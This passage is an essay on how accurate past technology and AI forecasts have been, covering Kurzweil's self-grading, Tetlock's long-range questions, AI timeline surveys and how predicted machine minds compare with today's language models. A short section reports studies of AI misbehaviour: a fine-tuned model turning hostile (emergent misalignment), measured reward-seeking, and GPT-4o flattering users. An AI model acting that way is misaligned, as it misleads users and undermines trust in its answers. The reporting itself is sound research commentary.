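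Kott and Perconti, both at the US Army Research Laboratory, reported much greater success in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018). They took 81 forecasts for 2020 from the work of five authors in the 1990s, one of whom had written a novel. They removed the original hedges, so a technology that might be available if research went well became one that would be available. Ten senior Army scientists graded the forecasts in their own fields, counting a forecast as entirely true if anyone in the world had built and fully tested the technology, was selling it, or was using it even experimentally. They could also give partial credit. The average score was 0.76.

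This figure is harder to interpret because it pools several authors. Two of them forecast that aircraft would carry lasers able to destroy other aircraft, and another forecast that no aircraft or ground vehicle would have laser weapons, so at least one of these forecasts was bound to do well.

Kott and Perconti also describe a small study of mental health care. In 1981 forecasters predicted that nine of 18 possible developments would happen within 30 years and that the other nine would not. They were right about 13. Someone tossing a coin for each would do at least that well about one time in twenty, so the result is encouraging but could be luck.

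| Forecasts | Horizon | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's innovations | 33 years | Experts rated it a good prediction or better | 45% |
| Fye and colleagues, shorter horizons | 1–10 years | Event happened close to the named year | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues, longer horizons | 11 years or more | Event happened close to the named year | 14% |
| Mental health care | 30 years | Development happened or not, as predicted | 72% |
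| Kott and Perconti's military forecasts | 20–30 years | Technology existed anywhere, with partial credit | 76% |

The low and high results in the table probably differ mainly because the graders used different criteria for success. Suppose someone in 1995 forecast a guided mortar shell for 2020 and an army had one by 2005. Kott and Perconti would count that as a success, but Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure because the shell arrived about seven years before the earliest date they would accept.

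Forecasts about computing did better than others in both studies that separated them. Albright found that about 80 per cent of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communication were right, compared with less than half in every other field. Kott and Perconti found an average score of 0.87 for sensing, communication and other information technologies, and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection. The gap is unlikely to be chance. Albright thought computers were easier to forecast because they were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, which fits the success of Moravec's price curve. But the successful forecasts from 1967 were about how widely people would use computers and how cheaply they would communicate, so they are not evidence that anyone could foresee how a machine would think.

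None of these studies measured what the forecasters missed. A list of 100 correct forecasts would still be a bad guide to the future if it left out the most important invention. Readers of old predictions sometimes complain that futurists failed to foresee the home computer or the web. In a discussion of *Futurism's Track Record*, one reply was that Murray Leinster's 1946 story *A Logic Named Joe* described networked home computers and something like a search engine. But writers published so much science fiction that somebody was likely to describe almost any invention, and nobody in 1946 could have known which story to believe.

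### Kurzweil's scores

Kurzweil has graded his own forecasts for 2009, made in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), at least twice. In a count quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, he judged that 89 of 108 predictions were entirely correct and another 13 came true within a few years. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions in the same book and rated 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two categories make up 86 per cent of the total, a figure he was still quoting when Fortune (2017) interviewed him.

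Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University, reported an independent check of Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 in *Assessing Kurzweil*. He divided them into 172 predictions and asked nine volunteers to mark each one true, weakly true, weakly false, false or impossible to decide. A second group of assessors came from Youtopia, a site where volunteers earned points for good works. Both groups rated the forecasts much less accurate than Kurzweil had. The software engineer Dan Luu later graded a list of Kurzweil's predictions from Wikipedia, with dates from 1985 to 2019, and his assessment was the harshest.

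| Grader | Predictions | Right or mostly right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, count of 108 | 108 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 147 | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 | 42% of ratings |
| Youtopia volunteers | 172 | 30% of ratings |
| Luu | 59 | 7% |

One forecast shows how graders could differ so much. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 intelligent roads, on which cars drive themselves, would be used for long-distance travel, though most local roads would still be conventional. In his interview with Fortune, he gave self-driving cars by 2009 as an example of a failed prediction, but said it was "not completely wrong", because experimental ones existed. One of Armstrong's volunteers explained in the comments on *Assessing Kurzweil* that the forecast had counted as two predictions. The volunteer had marked the one about intelligent roads false and the one about local roads true. Luu listed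 self-driving cars among the big changes in Kurzweil's picture of 2010 that had not happened.

Luu's treatment is the most sensible here. The statement that most local roads would stay as they were was obvious, and it only told readers how far the change would go. A forecaster who gets credit for such statements can raise their score by adding more of them. Counting predictions can also mislead when several depend on the same trend. Forecasts about chips in laptops, chips in supercomputers and the speed of programs are related in this way, so three successes may amount to little more than one.

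Graders also disagreed about what words meant. Kurzweil predicted that people would commonly have computers embedded in their clothing and jewellery. In his own review he called this correct, because people carried phones in their shirt pockets and pinned small music players to their blouses. This reading is strained, since a phone in a pocket is not embedded in the shirt. Luu considered a similar prediction that people would use computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Luu marked the whole prediction wrong because only the book-sized ones had arrived.

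Luu's strict grading can also hide useful predictions. Kurzweil predicted that neural networks and genetic algorithms (which improve programs by imitating evolution) would be in wide use by 2019. Luu marked this wrong because it required both, although neural networks were in wide use by then. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* thought that people in 1999 would have dismissed that idea. The half about neural networks was more useful for foreseeing machine intelligence than most of the predictions Kurzweil got entirely right, such as the continued growth of the world economy.

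Armstrong repeated the exercise for Kurzweil's 2019 forecasts, with worse results. In *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), volunteers graded 105 predictions. They often disagreed, most of all about whether computers were so common that a student without one rarely had a problem. Twelve per cent of their ratings were "true". Luu pointed out that this doesn't mean 12 per cent of the predictions were true, as some readers had assumed. The figure would have been about the same if one volunteer in eight had marked every prediction true and the rest had marked none true, in which case no prediction would have had majority support.

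Luu instead averaged the ratings for each prediction, and only 3 of the 105 averages rounded to "true". This method is also harsh, because a prediction that eight volunteers call true and two call false rounds to "weakly true". But averaging makes it equally hard for a prediction to round to "false", and 32 did. The difference is therefore good evidence that Kurzweil's 2019 forecasts mostly failed.

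### The dispute over Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, asked whether past failures are a reason to ignore present forecasts about AI. He wanted forecasters who had not become famous by being right, so he chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction, and considered only their non-fiction. Arb Research searched about a third of it and hired people to grade hundreds of predictions. Of the predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead, Asimov and Clarke got roughly half right and Heinlein about 35 per cent.

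Karnofsky called this record "fine", mainly because some of the successes were hard to foresee. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would use the screens of their telephones to study documents and photographs and read from books. Karnofsky thought this prediction would have been impressive even in 2004. Asimov was wrong about television, which he expected to show life-size ballets inside transparent cubes. Karnofsky was less impressed by Heinlein, whose successes included predicting that nobody would invent time travel.

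Luu reached the opposite conclusion after grading people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Luu gave accuracy scores of 7 per cent to Kurzweil, 3 per cent to the physicist Michio Kaku and 10 per cent to the business speaker Patrick Dixon. Others' predictions were too vague to score. Luu thought most of the futurists understood their subjects superficially, applied one or two big ideas to everything, and never examined their mistakes.

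The two men graded different people. Karnofsky did not pick forecasters for their successes, but a commenter on his essay suggested that his choice might have favored successful ones indirectly. Science fiction that gets the future badly wrong starts to look silly, so its authors may be less likely to be considered classic writers. Luu's list may have the opposite bias, because people who make a living as futurists have a reason to promise dramatic changes. Luu also scored a few good forecasters, but he picked them from memory and admitted that this could bias the comparison.

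Karnofsky and Luu also treated vague predictions differently. Arb Research sorted predictions into clearly right, clearly wrong, and "ambiguous or near miss", and Karnofsky left the last group out of his percentages. Luu objected that a near miss is still a miss. If 40 predictions are right, 40 are wrong and 20 are near misses, leaving out the near misses gives a score of 50 per cent, while counting them as failures gives 40. Luu also found items marked clearly right that were hardly predictions, such as a series of questions about whether computers would make professional sport less interesting.

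Heinlein's forecasts show how hard grading was. In 1949 he predicted that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. The graders marked this wrong, and a reader objected because people reached space in 1961. But Heinlein had been describing hospitals on the Moon for old people, so he probably meant travel for ordinary passengers. The same reader pointed out that the graders had marked as correct Heinlein's prediction that a continent-wide electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. The researcher who had collected the data agreed that this was a mistake and changed the grade to "ambiguous", though the reader still considered the prediction completely wrong.

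Some forecasts are too vague to check for accuracy. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, quotes a 1964 prediction that by 2000 automation would have progressed to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". He asks whether a machine would count if it did well on IQ tests but could do nothing else, or if it beat people at chess. By contrast, he quotes a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000. The true figure was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was a few per cent too high.

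Even with perfect grading, we could not judge whether half right is a good score without knowing how difficult the predictions were. Luu reports that the economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of his settled bets, mostly by betting against people who expected something drastic. Caplan's judgement is clearly good, but someone who read only his bets would learn little about what will change. By contrast, 7 per cent could be an excellent score for predictions that everyone else thought impossible. Luu considered this defence of Kurzweil and rejected it, because the few predictions Kurzweil got right were mostly dull.

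The obvious solution is to ask ordinary people to judge the same predictions when they are made. Records from a few hundred people would settle much of the argument. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* may have made such a record by accident. The commenter had read Kurzweil's book in high school when it came out, remembered marking in the margins which predictions seemed right, and offered to look for the copy.

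Without them, Luu has the better case about how far to trust a futurist's individual statements. Even Karnofsky's figures suggest that about half of them will be wrong. But Karnofsky was asking whether such forecasts deserve any attention, and for that question a few successes as specific as Asimov's telephone prediction matter a lot. He also hopes that modern AI forecasts will do better because forecasters now work harder and state probabilities, which is reasonable but mostly untested. Luu replied that putting a probability on a guess doesn't make it better informed.

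### Dates for human-level AI

In 2012 Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when machines would reach human-level intelligence. The most common answer, given in more than a third of the predictions, was 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts gave much the same dates as non-experts, and recent predictions looked much like old ones that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular theory that people expect the machines to arrive just in time to save them from dying, and found no support for it.

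I. J. Good, who proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion, repeatedly predicted that machine intelligence was roughly 20 years away. Muehlhauser traced Good's forecasts to their original sources. In 1959 Good expected a useful artificial brain in about 20 years. In 1962 he guessed 1978, 16 years away, and in 1970 he guessed about 1994, 24 years away.

A forecaster can reason well and still keep moving the predicted date. Suppose someone believes that each year there is a 4 per cent chance that a team will succeed. The chance of success reaches 50 per cent after 17 years. If nobody has succeeded ten years later and the estimate is unchanged, the 50 per cent point is still 17 years away. But the forecaster should lower the estimate, because the ten years of failure are some evidence that 4 per cent was too high, and they are the only feedback available.

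The 95 predictions are also less representative than they might seem. Contractors for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute collected them, and a later version of the collection kept 65. Muehlhauser found that 46 of these came from three groups: five from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from futurists who mostly knew each other from mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. People who talk to each other tend to arrive at similar dates, so agreement among the futurists is weaker evidence than it seems.

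The collection also leaves out people who preferred not to name a date. After the disappointments of the early 1970s, most AI researchers stopped publishing dates. The contractors found only three predictions from between 1971 and 1992, two of them Moravec's. In the 1972 survey of computer scientists, however, 42 per cent of respondents expected human-level machines to take more than 50 years. The cluster at 15 to 25 years may therefore reflect the sort of person who publishes a date more than what the field believed.

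This weakens the finding that experts forecast no better than anyone else. If only the most optimistic experts publish predictions, their dates will resemble those of optimistic amateurs, whatever the other experts think. AI Impacts later corrected errors in the data and found that people working specifically on general intelligence expected it sooner than other AI researchers did.

Some famous failed forecasts may have been misreported. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI research, as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Muehlhauser found that Minsky denied having said it, and that the article contained many other errors. John McCarthy told a reporter in 1977 that he thought such a machine would take five to 500 years. That range was too wide to be much use, but it reflected what people knew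 at the time better than the forecast attributed to Minsky did.

The early scientists were clearly too optimistic, but nobody can yet judge the collection as a whole, because many of its predictions are for dates that have not arrived. For example, a 2012 forecast of human-level AI in 15 to 25 years is for 2027 to 2037.

### Tetlock's long-range questions

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, avoided several of these problems by writing the questions himself. Beginning in the 1980s, he asked specialists for the probabilities of political and economic events. Each question had a fixed set of answers, so he could compare the specialists with random guessing. He later wrote that their accuracy "declined toward chance five years out", and people often quote this as a general limit on forecasting.

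Tetlock's early results do not support such a broad conclusion. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, Muehlhauser's 2019 essay, adds in its notes that the decline was smaller than Muehlhauser assumed when he first heard the claim. Only a few ten-year forecasts and no 25-year ones had come due when Tetlock published his results in 2005. According to the notes, ordinary participants in Tetlock's later tournament, the Good Judgment Project, did roughly no better than chance at choosing the more likely of two outcomes about a year before the answer was known. The best participants, whom Tetlock called superforecasters, did much better and were about as accurate a year ahead as four months ahead, though a year is still a short horizon.

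The 25-year forecasts came due in 2022. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues graded forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, and forecasts from 1997 about which borders would change. Specialists beat educated non-specialists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy declined for both as forecasts looked further ahead, and it declined faster on topics where specialists had shown no advantage at short range.

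This is good evidence against the idea that nobody can forecast anything 25 years ahead. But Tetlock and colleagues chose the questions to give forecasters a fair chance. They looked for slow changes with known causes and a base rate (the share of past cases in which the change happened) of 5 to 25 per cent over 25 years. They also warn that the samples were small and that forecasters had little time to think. The nuclear specialists' advantage was also fragile, since it would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war, though it would have grown if Iran had built a bomb by 2022.

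The researchers were also interested in whether people understand how risk builds up over time. If an event has a probability f of happening in each year, the probability that it happens at least once in T years is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

An event with a 1 per cent chance of happening each year has a 63 per cent chance of happening at least once in a century. People tend to underestimate this increase. Someone who gives an event a 10 per cent chance in the next five years, and sees no reason for the risk to change, should give it 41 per cent over 25 years, but many people would raise their estimate only a little.

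Forecasters of machine minds have no comparable base rate. Someone asking whether a country will build a nuclear bomb can count how many similar countries did, but nobody can count how many earlier civilisations built thinking machines or check what those machines were like. The formula can't replace a base rate, because it assumes that the yearly chance stays the same. A constant yearly chance of 2 per cent becomes 40 per cent over 25 years, but one that starts at 2 per cent and rises by one percentage point each year becomes 98 per cent. A small disagreement about whether research is speeding up can therefore change a forecast from unlikely to nearly certain.

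Muehlhauser expected similar trouble with Open Philanthropy's own forecasts, since many had no clear base rate and some were about things that had never happened. One partial remedy is to ask narrower questions that do have a record, such as how fast scores on a test have been rising. Another is to see which forecasters do well over a year or two. In Tetlock's data, those who were more accurate at short range also lost accuracy more slowly as the range grew, but the data covered only two topics, which is not enough to show that this holds for AI.

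### Feasibility, dates and details

After reading many old predictions and histories of technology, Muehlhauser gave his general impression in *Futurism's Track Record*. He thought that educated opinion nearly always greatly underestimates what will become technically possible, and that futurists judge this much better but often expect things too soon. He also thought that futurists, like everyone else, are bad at predicting a technology's long-term social effects and which workable inventions people will want to buy. He wished that someone would study the question properly.

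The graded forecasts mostly support him on dates. Kott and Perconti's graders, who judged whether a technology existed, gave an average score of 0.76, while only 14 per cent of Fye and colleagues' longer-range forecasts were close to the right year. The comparison is rough because the two sets of forecasts covered different things, but the difference is very large.

Kurzweil, for example, expected translating telephones to be in common use for many pairs of languages by 2009. In his review he defended this by pointing out that several translation apps for phones came out that year, but that would show only that such phones existed, not that they were in common use. Luu graded an earlier version of the prediction and called the technology "basically hopeless" in 2010 and still poor in 2022. By 2025 Google was selling a phone that translated calls as people spoke, in an imitation of the caller's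 voice. Kurzweil was right that engineers could build one, but his date was about fifteen years too early.

Kurzweil's forecasts are not all early by the same amount. *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* mentions a suggestion that most of his 2009 forecasts had come true by 2019. If so, a reader could improve them by adding ten years. But that would not have corrected his 2001 prediction that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. Luu notes that by 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date to 2029, which pushed it back by more years than had passed since the prediction.

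This case also shows that the claim that futurists are good at judging feasibility is hard to disprove. They get credit for knowing that an invention was possible if it arrives late, and they can say it is still on its way if it hasn't arrived. Kahn and Wiener's human hibernation may yet turn out to be feasible, and its absence by any given date can't prove otherwise. Muehlhauser tried to get around this by asking whether expert opinion was moving towards the futurists' views. He noted that few leading thinkers in 1955 expected machines with general intelligence and that many more did by the time he was writing. That is a sensible substitute, but expert opinion can
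 move in the wrong direction.

Futurists' failures to predict what people would want are easier to confirm. Kahn and Wiener were right that nuclear explosives could dig large holes, as American and Soviet engineers had already shown, but wrong that people would accept the fallout. Dixon roughly foresaw how cheap telephone lines would become and concluded that homes would have many of them, though he also expected mobile phones to spread quickly. A commenter on *Futurism's Track Record* gives the example of airships, which writers had imagined for two centuries before anyone built a useful one. The writers expected airships to capture cities and sink navies. They could not have known that airships would be too fragile and slow, because that depended on details of how they were built.

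People who knew a technology well sometimes did better. Luu was impressed by memos that Bill Gates and other Microsoft executives wrote in the 1990s. The executives foresaw that the web browser would become a platform for other programs and might matter more than Windows, and they understood how this could hurt their company. But they were writing about a technology they could already use, and mostly about the next few years. Steve Ballmer, who ran Microsoft after Gates, had access to the same kind of information and still said that the iPhone had no chance of winning a significant share of the market.

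Turing's forecast about the imitation game fits Muehlhauser's impression well. Turing was right that a machine could succeed at the game, but his date was about twenty-five years too early, and he was wrong about what interrogators would ask.

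## What machine minds were expected to be like, and what was built

Few of the predictions that Luu, Karnofsky and others graded were about how machines would think. People did make such predictions, though, and four questions help to compare them with the machines that now exist:

- How does the machine get its knowledge?
- Which abilities come first?
- How does it deal with people?
- Where do its goals come from?

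### The machines of 2026

The most capable general-purpose machines of 2026 are large language models, which get most of their knowledge from human text.

The AI systems that have been built have very uneven abilities. In 2026 AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Live Science reported in September that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents had solved it in 88 hours, though a mathematician disputes the credit for the method. Two months later the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid robot in ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in only 61 of 100 attempts.

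Language models talk with people in ordinary language and can play almost any character. In Jones and Bergen's imitation game, GPT-4.5 passed as human twice as often when it was told to play a shy young person. Training can also change a model's character by accident. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security flaws and didn't mention them. The model then gave hostile or dangerous answers about a fifth of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code. This did not happen when the users in the examples had asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model had apparently learned both how to write such code and what sort of character would write it.

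A model's goals come partly from the text it imitates and partly from later training, in which companies reward it for being helpful. These rewards can have unintended effects, such as the reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues measured. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. The company said a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

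### Simon and Newell's problem solvers

Simon wrote his 1957 talk with his colleague Allen Newell, and it covered much more than the chess forecast. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes it at length. Simon and Newell called a problem well-structured if someone could state it in numbers and solve it by a known method. Most of an executive's important decisions are not well-structured. For example, someone drafting a sick-leave policy "is searching for words, not numbers".

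Simon and Newell thought computers could solve ill-structured problems with heuristics, rules of thumb that usually lead to a solution without trying every possibility. A program looking for a proof might work backwards from the statement it has to prove and try the most promising steps first. With J. C. Shaw, they had written a program that found proofs in logic, and they also used it to predict how people would solve the same problems. They admitted there were still very few successful programs of this kind.

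Besides the chess forecast, they predicted that within ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, critics would accept a computer's music as having considerable aesthetic value, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements about them. None of these had clearly come true by 1967. A program called EQP settled the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, but not until 1996.

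Newell and Simon (1976) later proposed, in their heuristic search hypothesis, that machines like these solve problems by generating possible solutions and changing them step by step until one works. Today's models partly fit this description. Given a hard problem, they write out an attempt, check it, and often try something else. Simon and Newell were right that computers would handle problems expressed in words, and any language model can now draft a sick-leave policy. But they were mostly wrong about where the skill would come from. They wrote heuristics by hand after studying how people think, whereas today's models learned theirs from human text and from practice.

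Simon forecast which abilities machines would gain first better than his reputation suggests. He is notorious for predicting in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Muehlhauser quotes the rest of the passage, in which Simon expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in face-to-face services and in work in rough, irregular surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment. These were the jobs where he thought machines would outperform people by the least. He was right about rough manual work, although he offered only what he called "armchair analysis". He was less accurate about dealing with people, because machines could hold a conversation long before they could do most building work.

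In the same year, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider instead forecast a partnership in which people would set the goals and form the hypotheses while computers did the routine work. He thought this might last fifteen years before machines could do much thinking alone, but added that it could be ten years or 500, a range too wide for anyone to prove wrong. Many people do work with language models in this way, though the models also suggest hypotheses, which Licklider had reserved for people.

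### Dreyfus's case against rules

In 1965 the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that programs like Simon and Newell's would soon stop improving. One of his examples was betting on a horse race. A program can consider each horse's age, jockey and past results, but a horse might also be allergic to a plant near the track, or its jockey might have just quarrelled with its owner. People can ignore thousands of such facts and still notice the one that matters. Dreyfus thought a program working through explicit facts would either have to check them all and never finish, or leave some out and occasionally miss the one that decided the race.

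He saw a similar problem in language. The meanings of a sentence and its words depend on each other. People manage by leaving a word's meaning vague until they need to settle it, but he thought a digital computer had to settle the meaning of all the other words before it could settle the meaning of any one.

Dreyfus (1998) gave a simpler example in *Lecture by Professor Hubert Dreyfus Presented at UH 1/27/98*. Janet wants to buy Jack a kite for his birthday, and a friend warns her that he already has one and will make her take it back. Any four-year-old knows that "it" means the new kite, although the grammar points to the old one. A programmer could add a rule that people don't want two of the same thing, but the rule would be wrong for socks and banknotes, and it is unclear whether to put it with the program's knowledge of birthdays, toys or shops.

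In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, objected that Dreyfus treated his own failure to imagine how an algorithm could do something as a reason to think that none could. Papert was right. Dreyfus had predicted that computers would make little progress at games as complex as chess, and in 1967 a program called Mac Hack beat him at chess. He had also predicted that digital computers would never understand language in context, but language models run on ordinary digital computers and easily handle the story about the kite.

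Yet Dreyfus was right about the method he was criticising. Decades of work on explicit rules failed to give machines common sense, largely for the reasons he gave. According to The New York Review of Books, he rejected the idea that researchers could progress from simple problems to complex ones by doing more of the same. He was right about rules, but the same objection would have been wrong about neural networks, which improved enormously when researchers made them larger and gave them more text.

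Dreyfus's criticism changed with the technology. Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992), in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, declared the attempt to build general intelligence from rules a failure and thought neural networks more promising. Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, still expected networks to have trouble generalising, or applying what they had learned to new cases. They retold a legend about an army network that learned to spot tanks hidden among trees but failed on new photographs. The original pictures with tanks had all been taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to recognise shadows.

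The Dreyfuses concluded that a network would share our sense of how to generalise only if it also shared the brain's size, structure and initial connections, and had a human upbringing. This forecast about cognitive character is unusually clear, but it looks too strong. Language models have a very different structure from the brain and nobody brings them up, yet they usually understand what people mean by an example. In the forecast's favour, Betley's experiment shows that models still generalise in ways their trainers don't expect, and reading human text could count as a kind of upbringing. But the Dreyfuses also required a similar brain, and text turned out to be enough for most purposes without one.

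### Cyc

Douglas Lenat, an American computer scientist, agreed that machines lacked common sense but thought people could write it down. His Cyc project stores facts as relations between labelled items, so "Bob works as an engineer" links an item for Bob to an item for engineers. A separate program then reasons from these facts. Lenat thought AI programs learned slowly because they contained so little knowledge. He thought that once people had entered enough facts, Cyc could read and learn the rest by itself.

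Cyc's makers say it now contains about 25 million such statements. GPT-3 was trained on about 12,000 words or pieces of words for each one. Lenat was right that a machine needs an enormous amount of ordinary knowledge to be generally useful, which many researchers in the 1980s underestimated. But he mistakenly thought that a program had to be given much of that knowledge before it could learn from text.

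### The Age of Em

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes machine minds that would already have all their knowledge when first switched on. An em, short for emulation, is a copy of a particular person's brain. Engineers would scan the brain in fine detail, model how each type of cell behaves, and run the model on a computer. The em would have the person's memories, skills, motives and way of talking.

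Hanson could therefore use economics and psychology to predict how ems would live. He expected employers to copy the few hundred most productive people so many times that ems would earn barely enough to pay for their own hardware. A typical em would think about a thousand times as fast as a person. Some copies would exist for only a few hours to finish one job.

Nobody has made an em, a computer emulation of a human brain, or come close. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, but a human brain has several hundred thousand times as many. *The Age of Em* forecasts what would happen if ems were built, so it hasn't been proved wrong. But other machine minds have come first, and they have a different pattern of skills from ems and acquire their motives differently.

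Part of Hanson's forecast still fits today's AI models. A few models handle most of the work, companies run thousands of copies at once, and many copies stop after a single task. Hanson reached these conclusions by asking what happens when people can copy a skilled worker cheaply, and the answer doesn't depend much on whether the worker started as a human brain.

### The order in which abilities came

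In *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but hard or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. People now call this Moravec's paradox.

His explanation, that evolution has had far longer to perfect these skills than abstract thought, works better for movement than for sight. By about 2015, neural networks could sort photographs into a thousand categories about as accurately as a person. Fluent conversation came later, and advanced mathematics later still, although people have been speaking for a tiny fraction of the time that animals have been seeing. The supply of training examples explains this order better. The web contains billions of photographs and enormous amounts of text, but little record of how firmly a hand should grip a shirt. However, people mostly proposed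 this explanation afterwards, when it was much easier to find.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 352 machine learning researchers in 2016. For each of 32 tasks, a few dozen of them estimated when it would become feasible for AI. The table gives the year in which the combined forecast for each task reached a 50% chance.

| Task | Forecast | What happened |
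|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Robots could do it slowly by 2024 |
| Write simple programs in Python | 2024 | Done by early 2023 |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 2024 | No known success |
| Write a good school history essay | 2026 | Done in about 2023 |
| Compose a US Top 40 song | 2027 | Unclear |
| Write a New York Times bestseller | 2049 | Unclear |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | Done in 2025 |
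| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2059 | Done by 2026, for questions people had posed |

The researchers expected machines to fold laundry decades before they could do advanced mathematics, but the reverse happened. DeepSeek's DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, on which the best human score was 90. Many of the researchers must have heard of Moravec's paradox, but they still ranked the tasks roughly by how difficult people find them.

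Writing and art are harder to judge because two of the tasks depend on popularity. Deezer, a music streaming service, said in October 2026 that it received nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, but that they made up only 1 to 3 per cent of streams. These figures don't show whether a well-resourced company could produce a hit with AI if it tried.

Levermore (2023) graded all 32 tasks about six and a half years after the survey and judged that machines had done ten of them. The researchers' Brier score was 0.21, which Levermore considered fairly good. But someone who gave every task a 31 per cent chance would also have scored 0.21. The comparison is a little unfair to the researchers, because choosing that figure would have required knowing how many tasks would succeed. Still, it suggests that they knew more about the overall pace of progress than about which abilities would come first.

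The respondents did know something about the order in which machines would master the tasks. They had given eight of the tasks at least an even chance of being done by then, and machines had done four of these, compared with six of the other 24. The four that machines had not done were laundry and three kinds of computer game. The six unexpected successes mostly involved language, such as answering open-ended questions and writing code. The failures at games may be weak evidence of how hard those games are, since companies had largely lost interest in them. The survey asked what a leading laboratory could do within a year if it chose to, and nobody can observe that unless a laboratory tries.

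Respondents to larger surveys made the same mistake about mathematics. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023, and was still the latest large survey in early 2026 according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The researchers gave even odds that a machine could wire a new house within 17 years, prove publishable theorems within 22, and solve a problem like the Millennium Prize ones within 27. A machine solved a problem of that last kind within three years, but no robot is yet known to be wiring houses.

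Asked to name an occupation that machines would be among the last to take over, respondents most often chose a computing or mathematical job. They may have rated their own work as especially difficult because they knew its difficulties best. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies.

The 2023 survey also asked what AI systems would be like by 2043. More than 80 per cent of respondents thought it likely that at least some leading systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, and about as many expected some to talk like a human expert on most topics. Both were true by 2026. But researchers could already see early signs of both in 2023, and a single system would be enough to make either forecast correct. Respondents thought it least likely that AI would take actions to gain power. Their disagreement about this was more useful, because they could not yet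 see the answer.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in 2008 about whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it outpaced the rest of the world. They continued the argument in person in 2011 and in later writing. In 2023 a forum author called 1a3orn went through about 700 pages of it, looking for predictions that later events could test, and asked whose view would have left a reader less surprised by what happened.

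| Subject | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Nearer, according to 1a3orn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded knowledge | Cyc was promising | Cyc had almost no chance | Yudkowsky |
| Copied brains | Slightly likelier to come first | Other AI would come first | Yudkowsky |
| Computation | Progress comes when hardware is cheap enough | Better algorithms matter far more | Hanson |
| Sharing between systems | Designs will converge and improvements will spread | Designs will differ too much | Hanson |
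| Simple general methods | Many small improvements | A few deep insights | Unclear |

1a3orn concluded that Hanson had done slightly better overall. Yudkowsky's largest error was guessing that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as intelligent as a person's. The success of neural networks depended on far larger machines. Some readers replied that people in 2008 could have made rapid progress with today's algorithms. Others pointed out that a laptop can run a language model that took a great deal of computation to train, though such small models were much less capable than the best ones.

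Kaplan later disclosed that recent progress has come mainly from algorithms, which slightly supports Yudkowsky's view. But Hanson's was still closer to what happened, because Anthropic's researchers used large amounts of computing power to find those algorithms, and most progress seems to have come from many improvements rather than a few insights.

Most AI companies now use some version of the transformer, so an improvement to it can help programs that handle text, images or speech. Hanson predicted this by looking at other technologies, which often begin with many competing designs and then settle on one. Readers objected that companies usually train each new model from scratch, and that no one can simply move what one language model knows into another unless the two began as the same network. Hanson was right that methods would be shared, but these readers are right that knowledge is hard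 to transfer, as Yudkowsky had expected.

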